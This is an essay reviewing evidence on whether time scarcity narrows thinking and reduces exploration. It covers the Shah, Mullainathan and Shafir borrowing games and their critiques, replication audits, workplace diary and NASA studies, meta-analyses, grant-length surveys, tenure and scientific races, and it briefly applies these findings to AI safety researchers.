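Scarcity theory holds that being short of time changes how people think, whereas timed tests mostly measure how much people can do before time runs out. In *Scarcity* (2013), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that a shortage of anything people need, such as money, time or food, captures their attention. People then use the scarce resource more carefully but neglect whatever seems less pressing, an effect known as tunnelling. Mullainathan and Shafir also think that coping with a shortage uses up mental capacity, which they call a tax on "bandwidth".

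The theory predicts that people will borrow too much from the future, because they notice what a loan gives them now and overlook what they will owe later. Poor households take out payday loans, and busy people ask for extensions. A lecturer who finishes a paper by skipping the preparation for next week's class will start next week short of time again.

Mullainathan and Shafir themselves apply the theory to busy people, and their book opens with Mullainathan's missed deadlines. If they are right, researchers who feel short of time might neglect long-term work even when they estimate that it is worth doing, and so cut exploration more than a short horizon justifies.

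### Games in which players could borrow time

Most of the direct evidence for tunnelling comes from five experiments that Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published in 2012, each with 60 to 143 people. After another team failed to reproduce one of them, the three researchers repeated all five in *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), each with roughly 900 to 1,400 people.

In one experiment, people played a trivia game in which they guessed popular answers to survey questions. Some had 300 seconds for the whole game, or 15 seconds a question, and others had 1,000 seconds, or 50 seconds a question. They could move on early and save the remaining time. Some could also borrow time from later questions, either without interest or by repaying two seconds for every second borrowed.

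Players with little time borrowed a larger share of their budget, and borrowing lowered their scores. In the 2019 version, they scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower when they could borrow at interest than when they could not borrow, and about half a standard deviation lower when they could borrow without interest. This is probably because people think of the easy answers first, so a player who has to leave a question after 15 seconds gets to more new questions than one who borrows time to stay on it.

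The other experiments used similar budgets:

- In a second trivia game, borrowing shortened the player's later rounds.
- In a third, some players could see the next question in advance, which should have helped them decide when to move on.
- In a shooting game, people had either 30 shots (three per level) or 150 (15 per level).
- In a word game, people had few or many guesses and then took a test of attention.

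| Result | 2012: small budget / large budget | 2019: small budget / large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time borrowed, first trivia game | 22% / 8% | 29% / 8% |
| Share of time borrowed, when it shortened later rounds | 27% / 3% | 26% / 7% |
| Share of shots borrowed | 24% / 2% | 20% / 3% |
| Points per shot, without borrowing | 2.31 / 1.67 | 2.42 / 1.91 |
| Benefit of seeing the next question, in standard deviations | −0.04 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.15 |
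| Correct answers on the attention test, out of 80 | 45 / 53 | 44 / 42 |

Of the 13 analyses in the 2012 paper, nine replicated, two showed much weaker effects in the same direction, and two did not replicate. The last four all concerned the reasons for people's behaviour. For instance, people with few guesses no longer did worse on the attention test, and seeing the next question no longer clearly helped players with plenty of time. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity leads people to borrow too much, but that the evidence for neglect was weaker.

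### A different mindset or a different situation

tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, argue that the rules of the games explain the results better than a change in attention does. In the shooting game, players with few shots earned more points per shot, which Shah and colleagues took as a sign of focus. But every level began with seven targets, and each hit left fewer to aim at. In the 2012 data, the first shot on a level earned 2.81 points on average, the third 1.80 and the fifteenth 0.69. Players with three shots per level never took the later, less rewarding ones. On the first three shots, which everyone could take, the two groups did about equally well.

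The same problem affects the results on borrowing. Players could borrow only after using up their shots on a level. Those with small budgets ran out with targets still standing on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for those with large budgets. In those cases, players with small budgets borrowed 69% of the time, while players with large budgets always did. Tho Pesch and colleagues found a similar pattern in two of the three trivia games, including the one where borrowing shortened later rounds. They could not check the third game because the data did not record when players gave their correct answers.

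Few players with large budgets ever had to decide whether to borrow, and those who did may have been unusual. To avoid this problem, tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new shooting game with 174 people, in which players with few shots and players with many had the same number of chances to give up shots for insurance against losing points later. Eight of the ten policies were worth buying and two were not. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, players with few shots should have bought fewer of the good policies. They bought 4.7 on average and the others bought 4.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Players with few shots also bought fewer of the bad policies.

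As tho Pesch and colleagues point out, the theory has no clear rule for what falls inside the tunnel, so its defenders can explain almost any result afterwards. Here, for example, they could reply that insurance falls inside the tunnel and borrowing outside it.

Players with few shots took longer to aim than players with plenty, but the 2019 figures suggest that the gap appeared mainly because those with plenty sped up, rather than because those with few took extra care. On the first shot of the game, both groups typically took a little over three seconds. Across the opening shots of all levels, players with few shots still took about 3.3 seconds, while those with plenty took about 2.5. The players with plenty may have sped up because they had more practice or less reason to be careful.

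How a research team should respond to a shortage of time depends on whether the problem is its mindset or its situation. Suppose one team allows three weeks for each project and another allows 15 weeks for similar projects. The first will run over more often, and so will delay its next project more often, even if both teams make equally sensible decisions. Telling the first team to think more about the future would do little good. The team would benefit more from taking on fewer projects or leaving more slack in its schedule.

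### Missing a chance to save time

A real shortage of time might still make people overlook useful information. In *Scarcity impairs online detection and prospective memory*, Tomm and Zhao (2017) gave 90 students either 10 or 40 minutes to solve up to 50 visual puzzles. From the 24th puzzle on, every second puzzle was worth nothing, and a message near the bottom of the screen told students they could skip it. Only 27% of those with 10 minutes ever skipped one, compared with 49% of those with 40 minutes.

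However, students with less time got through fewer puzzles and so had fewer chances to see the message. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of available skips they used. The shooting game had much the same problem, since its groups had different numbers of chances to borrow.

Tomm and Zhao moved the message in two further experiments. When it was directly under the puzzle, the groups no longer differed clearly in how many students skipped. When it was in the far corner, few students in either group noticed it. These results fit the idea that time pressure narrows attention to the middle of the screen, but Tomm and Zhao did not test whether the effect of time pressure differed between positions.

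Their last experiment is slightly better evidence for neglect. They told 90 students at the start which puzzles they could skip and gave them either five or 20 minutes. Those with five minutes used a smaller share of their skips, but the result was right at the usual threshold for significance. A researcher in a hurry might also forget a shortcut they learned about months ago, in which case a written reminder should help.

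Another experiment with real time budgets suggested the opposite, that scarcity can make judgement more consistent. In *How Scarcity Frames Value* (Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan, 2014), 74 people played a game with a small or large amount of time and then imagined losing 10 seconds. Players with plenty of time thought the loss mattered less if they had just been thinking about the whole game instead of a single round. Players with little time gave similar ratings either way. Another team repeated the experiment with about 200 people as part of a larger audit and did not replicate the result.

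### The audit of 20 studies

O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) ran that audit, *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, to find out how well research on scarcity holds up in general. They started with 198 articles that cited the 2012 paper and found 23 with scarcity experiments they could run online. If an article had several suitable experiments, they chose one at random. They ended up with 20 studies, published their plans in advance and used 2.5 times as many participants as the original studies.

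Only four of the 20 replications gave statistically significant results. Sixteen effects were smaller than in the original studies, and six of the 20 were in the opposite direction. In three of the four successful replications, researchers asked people to think about being short of money and then make a financial or consumer decision. O'Donnell and colleagues advised building on that kind of study and being wary of claims that reminders of scarcity affect mental ability, well-being or attitudes to products.

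In a 2022 correction, the replication team acknowledged that two of the 20 original findings had not been significant. They also withdrew one replication, because its materials differed from the original's, and ran it again. Shah and three colleagues had pointed out errors in the analysis of two other studies, but fixing these hardly changed the results. Both groups of critics published letters in 2023, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* and *Auditing the value of empirical audits*. Even without the two nonsignificant findings and the withdrawn replication, only four of the remaining 17 replications succeeded.

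Most of these studies were about money, or about reminders of scarcity in general. Of the 17 papers listed in FORRT's online atlas of replications, only two clearly concern time: the study of imagined lost seconds and one on how people set wage rates. Neither was among the four successes. The low success rate is therefore a reason to distrust experiments that use short reminders of scarcity, but it is only weak evidence about people who have had too much to do for a year.

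Later studies have also failed to support the claim about mental capacity. In a well-known experiment described in *Replicating scarcity* (Collins, 2022), shoppers imagined a car repair and then took a reasoning test. Mullainathan and Shafir reported that thinking about a $3,000 bill instead of a $300 one lowered poorer shoppers' scores by the equivalent of 13 to 14 IQ points. The audit repeated one version of this experiment and found no significant effect. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance* (2025) tested 4,280 people with words related to poverty or abundance and found strong evidence that these did not affect the attention of poorer and richer people differently. Imagining a bill is milder than being in debt, though, so people with serious money worries may still find it harder to think.

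Two other results bear on whether scarcity makes people explore less. Zhu and Ratner had reported that people choose more of their favourite when every option is scarce. In one of their experiments, people who imagined a shop with only a few yoghurts of each flavour left chose more of their favourite flavour. The audit's replication of a study from this research found no significant effect. *Four Failures to Demonstrate that Scarcity Magnifies Preference for Familiarity* reports four unsuccessful attempts to show that scarcity makes people prefer familiar things more strongly. These results weaken the case that scarcity by itself makes people stick with what they know, although liking something familiar is different from choosing it over an option that might teach you more.

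### Whether scarcity makes people more inventive

The best-known claimed benefit of scarcity is that it makes people more creative. Mehta and Zhu (2016) argued in *Creating when you have less* that thinking about scarcity puts people in a "constraint mindset" that reduces functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual purpose. Someone who overcomes it might use a brick as a doorstop.

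Mehta and Zhu reported that, across six experiments, scarcity led people to find more novel uses for products without making those uses less suitable. According to a University of Illinois article on the research, people who had not been thinking about either scarcity or abundance did about as well as those thinking about abundance. Mehta attributed this to abundance being the normal state of life in the United States.

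The idea soon reached managers. The website Business Psychology suggested having staff write for three minutes about childhood experiences of scarcity before discussing a difficult problem. But remembering childhood scarcity is very different from working under a deadline.

The audit repeated one of the six experiments with 319 people and did not find the effect. According to FORRT's entry on the paper, 27% of people in the scarcity condition solved the problem, compared with 29% in the abundance condition. The difference was in the opposite direction from the original finding and was not significant. With groups of this size, the true effect of scarcity could plausibly be anything from about 14 percentage points worse to 10 points better, so the replication does not rule out a modest benefit. The audit also did not test the other five experiments. For now, the claim that scarcity helps creativity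 is about as poorly supported as many of the claims that scarcity harms thinking.

### What still holds for people short of time

The most dependable result about time scarcity is that people with small time budgets borrow more from later rounds and do worse when they can borrow. It appeared in two trivia games with large samples, and tho Pesch and colleagues dispute its cause but not the result itself. Research teams can expect tight schedules to produce many overruns, and it would help them to track which work loses time as a result. If the time always comes from the weeks set aside for trying new directions, a team could end up exploring very little without having decided to.

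Not every overrun is a mistake. In the games, points came easily early on and the penalty for borrowing was known, but the last two weeks of a research project may be the ones that produce the result.

It is still unclear whether a shortage of time also changes how people think. One way to find out is to look for effects that outlast the shortage, as with the groups that kept rushing after their time limit was relaxed. A registered experiment, *Attention Allocation under Scarcity*, was due to run from June to November 2026. It measures attention and decision quality in a round where everyone has the same budget. If people who have just had too little still divide their attention differently in that round, that would support scarcity theory much better than the borrowing games did.

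## Studies of time pressure at work

Most of the experiments on scarcity and creativity lasted an hour or less, whereas employees can be short of time for months. Studies of employees have had conflicting results. In the best-known diary study, people thought less creatively on their most pressured days. In a five-year study of scientists and engineers, those under more pressure went on to do better work. Across dozens of studies, the average correlation between time pressure and innovation is close to zero.

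### Creative thinking on pressured days

*Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002) draws on more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 employees on 22 project teams in seven US companies. In each entry, the employees rated the day's time pressure on a seven-point scale, rated their own creativity that day and described an event that stood out. The researchers read the descriptions for signs of creative thinking, such as having an idea, making a discovery or looking for a new way around a problem.

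People were 45% less likely to show creative thinking on days they rated 7 for pressure, the highest rating, than on other days. For example, someone who thought creatively on 20 out of 100 other days would do so on 11 out of 100 days rated 7.

The effect also seemed to last. The more pressure people felt on one day, the less likely they were to think creatively over the next two days. Similarly, the laboratory groups kept rushing after their time limit was relaxed. But busy periods often run for several days, so the later days may have been pressured too. To show that the effect lasts, a study has to compare later days that were equally busy.

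People generally thought they had been more creative on high-pressure days, although their diaries showed they had been less so. Perhaps they mistook getting a lot done for being creative. Researchers who say they do their best thinking under pressure may be making the same mistake, so a team would learn more about how pressure affects its creativity by keeping a dated record of new ideas than by asking its members.

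Hadley explained to Melymuka in *Beating the clock* that exploring takes time and that people under pressure think more narrowly. Other differences between the days could also explain part of the drop, even though the diaries followed the same people throughout. People at the end of a rushed day may write less and leave out an idea they had. Pressured days may also cluster near the end of a project, when the remaining work is testing and writing up, which requires fewer new ideas.

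Comparing people instead of days gives a much weaker result. Song and colleagues list two correlations between pressure and innovation, −.02 and −.06, from Amabile's 2002 research with 177 people. So employees with busier jobs may have been about as creative as their colleagues.

### Working "on a mission"

People did think creatively on some high-pressure days. Amabile and colleagues described them as "on a mission" on those days, and "on a treadmill" on high-pressure days without creative thinking.

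On mission days, people could concentrate on one important problem for much of the day because nobody interrupted them or someone kept interruptions away. They believed the problem was urgent and understood why, so they saw the pressure as a challenge. When they worked with others, they more often worked with one person than with a group. On treadmill days, meetings, unrelated requests and last-minute changes of plan broke up their time, and they often saw little point in the rush.

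Mission days were uncommon. The researchers also identified these conditions by looking back at days that had gone well, which makes it hard to say what caused what. Someone who has just solved a problem may describe it as important, while someone who is stuck may remember every interruption. The diaries also don't show whether any one of the conditions would help without the others. A research group that already believes its work is urgent has only some of these conditions. It could try keeping mornings free of meetings, which might help only a little but would take little effort.

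People with plenty of time weren't always creative either. On some low-pressure days they were "on autopilot", doing routine work with little encouragement to try anything new. They were more creative when they felt they were exploring, which the researchers called being "on an expedition". *Creativity, Innovation and Motivation*, a page on Amabile's Progress Principle website, later described low to moderate pressure as generally best for creativity.

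How people organise their time may matter as well as how much they have. In *Planning New Ideas*, Van Eerde, Beeftink and Rutte analysed diaries from 68 research and development engineers covering 412 workdays. Engineers who were more inclined to manage their time were more creative on average, and their creativity varied less from day to day.

### When moderate pressure goes with the most creativity

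Activation theory predicts that people are most creative under moderate pressure. Baer and Oldham (2006), in *The curvilinear relation between experienced creative time pressure and creativity*, looked for this inverted-U pattern among 170 employees working under 10 supervisors at a manufacturing organisation. They asked about "creative time pressure", the feeling of having too little time to develop new ideas.

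The inverted U appeared in employees who both scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new things, and received support for creativity from supervisors and coworkers. A curious engineer with encouraging colleagues might therefore benefit from a deadline that would not help an equally curious engineer whose boss dislikes new ideas.

The evidence for the curve is weak. If half of the 170 employees were high on openness, half had good support and the two were unrelated, only about 42 people would have met both conditions. A few very busy, uncreative people could produce the curve in so small a group. Across all the employees, the correlation between pressure and creativity was −.24, according to Song and colleagues' table. A manager who read only that moderate pressure is best could easily make things worse for most of the staff.

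### Five years in a NASA laboratory

In *Time Pressure and Performance of Scientists and Engineers*, Andrews and Farris (1972) studied a NASA division that tested how extreme physical conditions affect materials. In 1965, 117 scientists and engineers filled in a questionnaire, and 118 did so five years later, 78 of them for the second time. Respondents estimated how much of a typical month they spent under each of five levels of pressure from other people, ranging from completely relaxed to behind on important deadlines.

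Supervisors and senior colleagues ranked the people whose work they knew on three qualities: usefulness to the organisation, innovation (opening up useful new lines of research) and productiveness (extending established ones). Andrews and Farris adjusted the rankings for training and experience.

Pressure in 1965 correlated .49 with usefulness over the next five years. People who had spent at least half their time relaxed later ranked at the 34th percentile on average, and those who had spent at least half of it under great pressure ranked at the 74th. Usefulness in the first period correlated only .10 with later pressure. Andrews and Farris took the difference as a sign that pressure had improved performance, because the second correlation should have been larger if good performers just attracted more pressure. The pattern also held among non-supervisors. Higher pressure predicted more innovation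 and productiveness too.

This is the strongest evidence that pressure can help scientists, but there are other ways to explain it:

- Managers may recognise talent before the rankings reflect it. If they give urgent projects to a promising newcomer whose reputation catches up later, pressure will predict performance without causing it.
- Some people may have left because they coped badly. Of the 117 people in the first wave, 39 did not take part in the second, and losing the casualties of pressure would make it look more beneficial.
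- Supervisors made up about two-thirds of the judges, and they may have found people useful because those people did the work the laboratory needed urgently.

The samples were also small. With 78 people, a correlation of .49 is compatible with a true value from about .30 to .64, and a correlation of .10 with one from about −.13 to .32. Only 8% of the first group, or about nine people, spent half or more of their time under great or extreme urgency, while 27% spent more than half of theirs under none. The study is therefore better evidence about the difference between a relaxed job and a moderately busy one than about what happens when everyone is rushed.

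The study also provides little evidence about exploration. Its definitions of innovation and productiveness are close to exploration and exploitation, but the three performance measures correlated at .7 to .8 with each other. Judges who rated a scientist highly on one usually did so on the others. Scientists under pressure may have tried more new directions, or they may just have had better reputations overall.

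Almost everyone wanted some pressure, and high performers wanted more of it. But innovation and productiveness were low in people under much more pressure than they wanted. Beauvais (1992), in *The effects of perceived pressures on managerial and nonmanagerial scientists and engineers*, found that PhD-level staff at a large energy laboratory who felt excessively pressured reported more strain and less satisfaction. Andrews and Farris cite another study, of 22 scientific laboratories, that found no significant relationship between time pressure and how managers rated the laboratory's performance.

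The NASA results are consistent with the diaries. A scientist may have few ideas in the week before a deadline and still open up more new lines of research over five years than a colleague whose results nobody is waiting for.

### What the pooled studies find

The meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues covered 44 samples and 14,694 people. The average correlation between time pressure and innovative performance was .03, which was not distinguishable from zero, but the correlations varied widely between studies. Their standard deviation was .23, whereas chance alone would produce only about .05 in samples of that average size. If the correlations followed a bell curve, about one in six would be −.20 or lower, and nearly one in four would be .20 or higher.

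| Group of studies | Samples | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies of individuals | 44 | .03 | −.04 to .10 |
| Other people rated innovation | 14 | −.06 | −.17 to .06 |
| Employees rated their own innovation | 30 | .06 | −.02 to .15 |
| Team members depended little on each other | 21 | −.10 | −.20 to −.003 |
| Team members depended heavily on each other | 23 | .13 | .05 to .21 |
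| Studies of whole teams | 6 | .25 | .13 to .37 |

Dependence on teammates made the clearest difference. Perhaps people who work closely together can divide urgent tasks, or pool their knowledge when nobody has time to learn everything alone. But such teams also do different kinds of work, so putting solitary researchers into teams would not necessarily protect them from time pressure's effects.

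Time pressure had a slightly more favourable link with creativity when people rated themselves than when others rated them. People may feel more creative under pressure than they are, as in the diaries, but chance could easily explain the difference. Pressure had a clearer link with proactive behaviour at work, at .20, so people in a hurry may take more initiative without having more original ideas.

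Song and colleagues pooled 50 samples and found a slightly higher average correlation of .105. They also reported the J-shaped relationship they had predicted, with a benefit only at higher pressure. To test it, they checked whether pressure and innovation were more strongly correlated in studies with higher average pressure. The correlation rose by an average of .216 for each extra point of average pressure.

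That is weak support for a J-shape. The studies with high average pressure may have covered different jobs or used different questionnaires, and comparing studies can't show how one person responds as pressure rises. The confidence interval for the .216 ran from .001 to .431, so even a small error could make the result non-significant, and there do seem to be errors. Two studies in the table have identical figures, and eight others each appear twice with the same number of people, although the analysis treated all 50 samples as independent.

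One of those repeated studies, of 258 employees, has correlations of .47 and −.24 for what looks like the same measure of pressure. It probably measured two kinds of innovative behaviour. If so, pressure went with more of one kind and less of the other, which may be the most interesting result, and averaging the two correlations hides it.

Song and colleagues also surveyed 645 employed MBA students twice, a month apart, and again found a J-shape, but its form depended on supervisors' feedback. Among students whose supervisors gave feedback that helped them develop, higher pressure went with more learning at work once it passed a certain level, while among those who got little such feedback, higher pressure went with less learning. The students rated their own learning and innovation, so repeating the survey with ratings from someone else would be useful.

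### How opposite effects cancel out

An average near zero can mean that pressure does nothing, or that it helps and harms by similar amounts. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, surveyed 342 pairs of supervisors and employees at three points in time and found signs of both benefit and harm. Pressure was linked to more burnout, which was linked to less creativity. It was also linked to more job crafting, in which people reshape their own work (for example, by automating a weekly report to save time), and job crafting was linked to more creativity.

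Suppose that a one-standard-deviation increase in pressure raises burnout by 0.4 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of burnout lowers creativity by 0.3. The effect through burnout is 0.4 × −0.3, or −0.12. If the same increase in pressure raises job crafting by 0.3, and each standard deviation of crafting raises creativity by 0.4, the effect through crafting is 0.3 × 0.4, or +0.12. The two effects add up to zero, even though pressure has changed both burnout and job crafting.

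These numbers are invented, but they show why the balance could differ between workplaces. If employees had more freedom to change their jobs and pressure raised crafting by 0.5, the total would become +0.08. With no such freedom, only the −0.12 would remain. Yu and Wang found that the strength of the two paths depended on how much employees focused on gains and advancement, and on how well their leaders managed the team's time.

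Supervisors rated creativity in this study, which is better than relying on employees alone. But the employees reported their own pressure, burnout and crafting, and someone who is already burned out may feel short of time with a workload that others find manageable. Burnout could therefore be a cause of the reported pressure as well as an effect of it.

People can react in opposite ways to pressure to produce ideas, as they can to time pressure. *Creative Performance Pressure as a Double-Edged Sword for Creativity* reports a study of 206 people in China in which pressure to be creative was associated with more creativity when people saw it as a challenge and less when they saw it as a hindrance.

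Effects could also cancel if pressure reduces one kind of creativity and leaves another alone. Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions about this in 203 knowledge workers from 41 organisations in China. They measured pressure first, asked the workers 15 days later where they looked for knowledge, and had supervisors rate creativity 15 days after that.

People under more time pressure looked for knowledge outside their organisation less (r = −.26), and people who looked outside less had fewer radically new ideas. People looked for knowledge inside the organisation most when pressure was slightly above average, and this search was associated with more small improvements to existing methods. A single creativity score would have combined radically new ideas with small improvements. This is one of the few workplace results that bear directly on exploration, and it fits the worry that busy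 people stay close to what they know.

The loss was small, though. Each extra point of pressure on a seven-point scale was associated with a drop of about 0.04 points in radical creativity through reduced outside search. The drop was even smaller among people who planned well ahead, for example by setting quarterly goals. A team could reasonably include some reading outside its field in its quarterly plan, but people who already plan that way may keep looking outside for reasons other than their planning.

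### Why pressured people may differ from their colleagues

Except for the diary studies, nearly all of these studies compare different people. Managers may give the hardest work to the most inventive people, and colleagues bring their problems to whoever is good at solving them. Andrews and Farris cite two studies in which scientists named as helpful by more colleagues also felt more time pressure. Both patterns would make time pressure look better for creativity than it is.

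Creativity can also cause time pressure, because every new idea gives an inventive person one more thing to try. People who struggle with their jobs could produce the opposite pattern, because they take longer over each task and so feel short of time, but produce little that is new.

Self-ratings can also be biased. Someone having a miserable month may report more pressure and fewer ideas than there really were, while someone who takes pride in being busy may exaggerate both. Measuring pressure first and creativity a few weeks later reduces the influence of a passing mood, but not of lasting differences in personality or ability.

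None of these studies assigned time pressure at random. A company with many similar teams could do so, within limits, by randomly choosing which teams get an extra month on their next project and having outsiders judge the results. It would also need to score the ideas the teams tried and abandoned, because a team with the extra month might explore several more directions and still hand in the same kind of product.

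## Evidence from scientists' careers, grants, races and emergencies

Most studies of employees rely on someone's opinion of how creative a person is. Scientists leave a better record, because their papers show which topics they worked on, when they changed direction and how much other people used the results. But a scientist who tries a new direction for a year and gives up may publish nothing about it, so published papers understate exploration, especially failed exploration.

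Scientists also rarely gain or lose time without something else changing. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) looked at about 222,000 grants to large American research institutions and found that grants lasting one year longer were worth about $500,000 more on average. If scientists with long grants take more risks, the extra money could be the reason.

### Long grants that forgive early failure

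Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two groups of accomplished biomedical scientists in the United States. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that tolerates early failure. The other was funded by the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, whose grants are generally smaller and shorter and come with more conditions. According to Myers and Tham's summary, the Howard Hughes scientists produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change the direction of their research.

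We would expect this pattern from people who explore more. If the institute had just picked better scientists, they should have had more successes but not more failures. But it might have picked people who already liked taking risks, and people who write more papers will tend to have more successes and more failures.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the Howard Hughes scientists also had more money and more freedom. Azoulay emphasized how funders treat failure, telling MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

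The earlier worked example shows how much this could matter. A researcher with 22 months left produces 22 units of results without testing a new direction, 40 if they test one and it succeeds, and 20 if they test one and it fails. Testing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.1. If the funder reviews progress after six months and cuts off anyone whose test failed, a failed test yields only 4 units and the chance of success has to be above 0.5, even though the grant is the same length. So a research organisation that reviews its staff every quarter may get very little exploration out of five-year funding, and it could get more by changing what happens after a failed project.

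### What professors say they would do with more time

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute has since lengthened its grants from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Myers and Tham tested that idea with imaginary grants, which let them vary time and money separately. They emailed about 132,000 professors at large American institutions and analysed answers from 4,175. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of random length, from two to ten years, and random size, from $100,000 to $2 million. They then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five.

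The effects in this table are in percentage points and follow from the published estimates:

| Change | Share who picked it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Make ongoing projects bigger | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
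| Be more accurate or reliable | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of the ten effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Professors cared less about speed when the grant was longer or larger, and a larger grant made them more likely to expand ongoing projects. A longer grant had an estimated effect close to zero on new directions, but the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 2.6.

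This is the cleanest test of extra time in the research on scientists, and it suggests that more time mostly reduces hurry without making people more adventurous. It also makes money a less likely explanation for the Howard Hughes results, since larger grants did not lead professors to favour new directions. If anything, larger grants made them favour new directions less, perhaps because a new direction needs specialised staff who are hard to find.

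Tenured professors, who hold permanent posts, were an exception. Doubling the length of the grant raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among them than among others. A professor whose university will decide on their tenure in three years gains little freedom from an eight-year grant. For the same reason, an alignment researcher on a one-year contract may not become bolder just because their AI timeline gets longer.

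In a second experiment, professors compared a shorter grant with a longer one and named the amount that would make the two equally attractive. On average, they would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for each extra year. Most expected to raise more money later, so the end of one grant would not have ended their research. A researcher who thinks that useful work will stop in two years would not expect a later grant. The experiment may therefore be weak evidence about the effects of a short horizon, though it is informative about due dates.

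The survey also recorded what professors thought they would do with a windfall, and they could be as wrong about that as employees in the diary research were about when they were creative. Only about 3% of those who received the email completed the survey, although Myers and Tham found that respondents' funding and publications were similar to other professors'.

### Before and after tenure

A professor working towards tenure faces a real deadline, since being refused normally means leaving the university. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, examining everything they published in the five years before and the five years after.

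After tenure, a smaller share of researchers' papers were hits, meaning that their citations put them in the top 5% for their subfield and year. A larger share counted as novel, meaning that they drew on an unusual combination of earlier work. Researchers' most cited paper tended to come before tenure and their most novel one after it.

To see whether scientists changed topics after tenure, the researchers grouped each person's papers by the references they shared. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic, about a third dropped at least one, and almost everyone continued some of their earlier work. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, because whatever mid-career date we picked, some topics would appear only after it. They do show that established scientists usually add new topics while keeping some old ones.

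Publication rates clearly correlate with the tenure clock. They rose steeply until about the year of tenure and then levelled off or fell, whether researchers got tenure six or 14 years after their doctorate. Graduates of similar programmes who went to Europe or to American government laboratories showed no such change.

Novelty changed more gradually, with no obvious break at tenure. It may grow with experience, in which case it would have risen anyway. But a new line of work can take years to be published, which would blur any sudden change in what people chose to work on.

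The fall in hits may also partly reflect selection, because the main sample contains only people who received tenure. Universities favour candidates with well-cited papers, and some of those papers will have done well partly by luck, which we wouldn't expect to continue at the same rate. People whose risky projects failed before tenure may have left, so they would be missing from the sample. Both effects would make the years before tenure look more successful than they were for the whole group facing the deadline.

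Even so, the results fit the NASA study, in which scientists under more pressure later had better reputations. A deadline could lead people to produce work that their colleagues value now, while discouraging unusual combinations that may take longer to catch on. Tripodi and colleagues can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the threat of losing one's job, because tenure removes both at once. Professors also tend to gain students, grants and administrative duties around this time.

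### Racing to publish first

Scientists can also feel short of time because someone else might publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit each structure in the public Protein Data Bank, which includes scores for how well the structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of the work, regardless of how important or popular the protein is.

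Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They used things scientists could have known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They called this predicted number the project's potential, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

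High-potential projects were four percentage points (about 60%) more likely than low-potential ones to involve a race between teams. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, so the most rushed work was on the questions that other scientists cared about most. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which means a randomly chosen high-potential structure would be worse than a randomly chosen low-potential one about 69% of the time.

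Important proteins might be harder to work with. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, but this made little difference. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public funding to solve a wide variety of structures and are less interested in publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of other teams'. If difficulty explained everything, potential and quality should be just as closely related in these groups. The relationship was weaker, which is consistent with competition being part of the cause.

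In a survey experiment covering several fields, Hill and Stein varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that fear of losing a race makes scientists hurry and that hurrying lowers quality.

How much a team should rush depends on what it loses by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure received 21% fewer citations. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of publishing in the next month. A team that waits that month loses 10% of 21%, or about 2%, of its expected citations. Another month of checking is worthwhile for the team if it raises citations by more than that. If the rival's chance is 50%, the checking has to raise them by more than about 10%.

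Society loses less than the team does, because it gets the structure no matter who publishes first. But it may also have to pay to fix rushed work. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually needed a new experiment, at around $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971. Any benefit to other scientists from having a rough structure two months earlier would offset some of that cost.

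A short AI timeline creates a different kind of hurry from the races in structural biology. If researchers mainly want a safety problem solved before some date, a rival who solves it first has helped them. They have no reason to skip checks just to win, although they may still do so if their jobs depend on credit. They also may not be able to repair bad work later, which makes early mistakes more harmful than in structural biology.

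The study is weaker evidence about exploration, since everyone in it was solving protein structures, but it does show competition drawing teams towards the same few questions. The structural genomics groups' work was closer to exploration, because they were supposed to cover a wide range of structures to make later ones easier to solve. A field that wants some of its members to work this way may need to pay them for coverage and stop judging them by who publishes first.

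### Changing topic

Some evidence supports the fear that churn harms research. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a paper has less impact the further its authors have moved from their earlier work. Other studies also find advantages in specialising. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that being one standard deviation more specialised was associated with about 26% more impact per paper for biomedical researchers. It compared researchers with themselves at other times, so permanent differences in talent can't explain the result. The advantage was smaller for researchers later in their careers.

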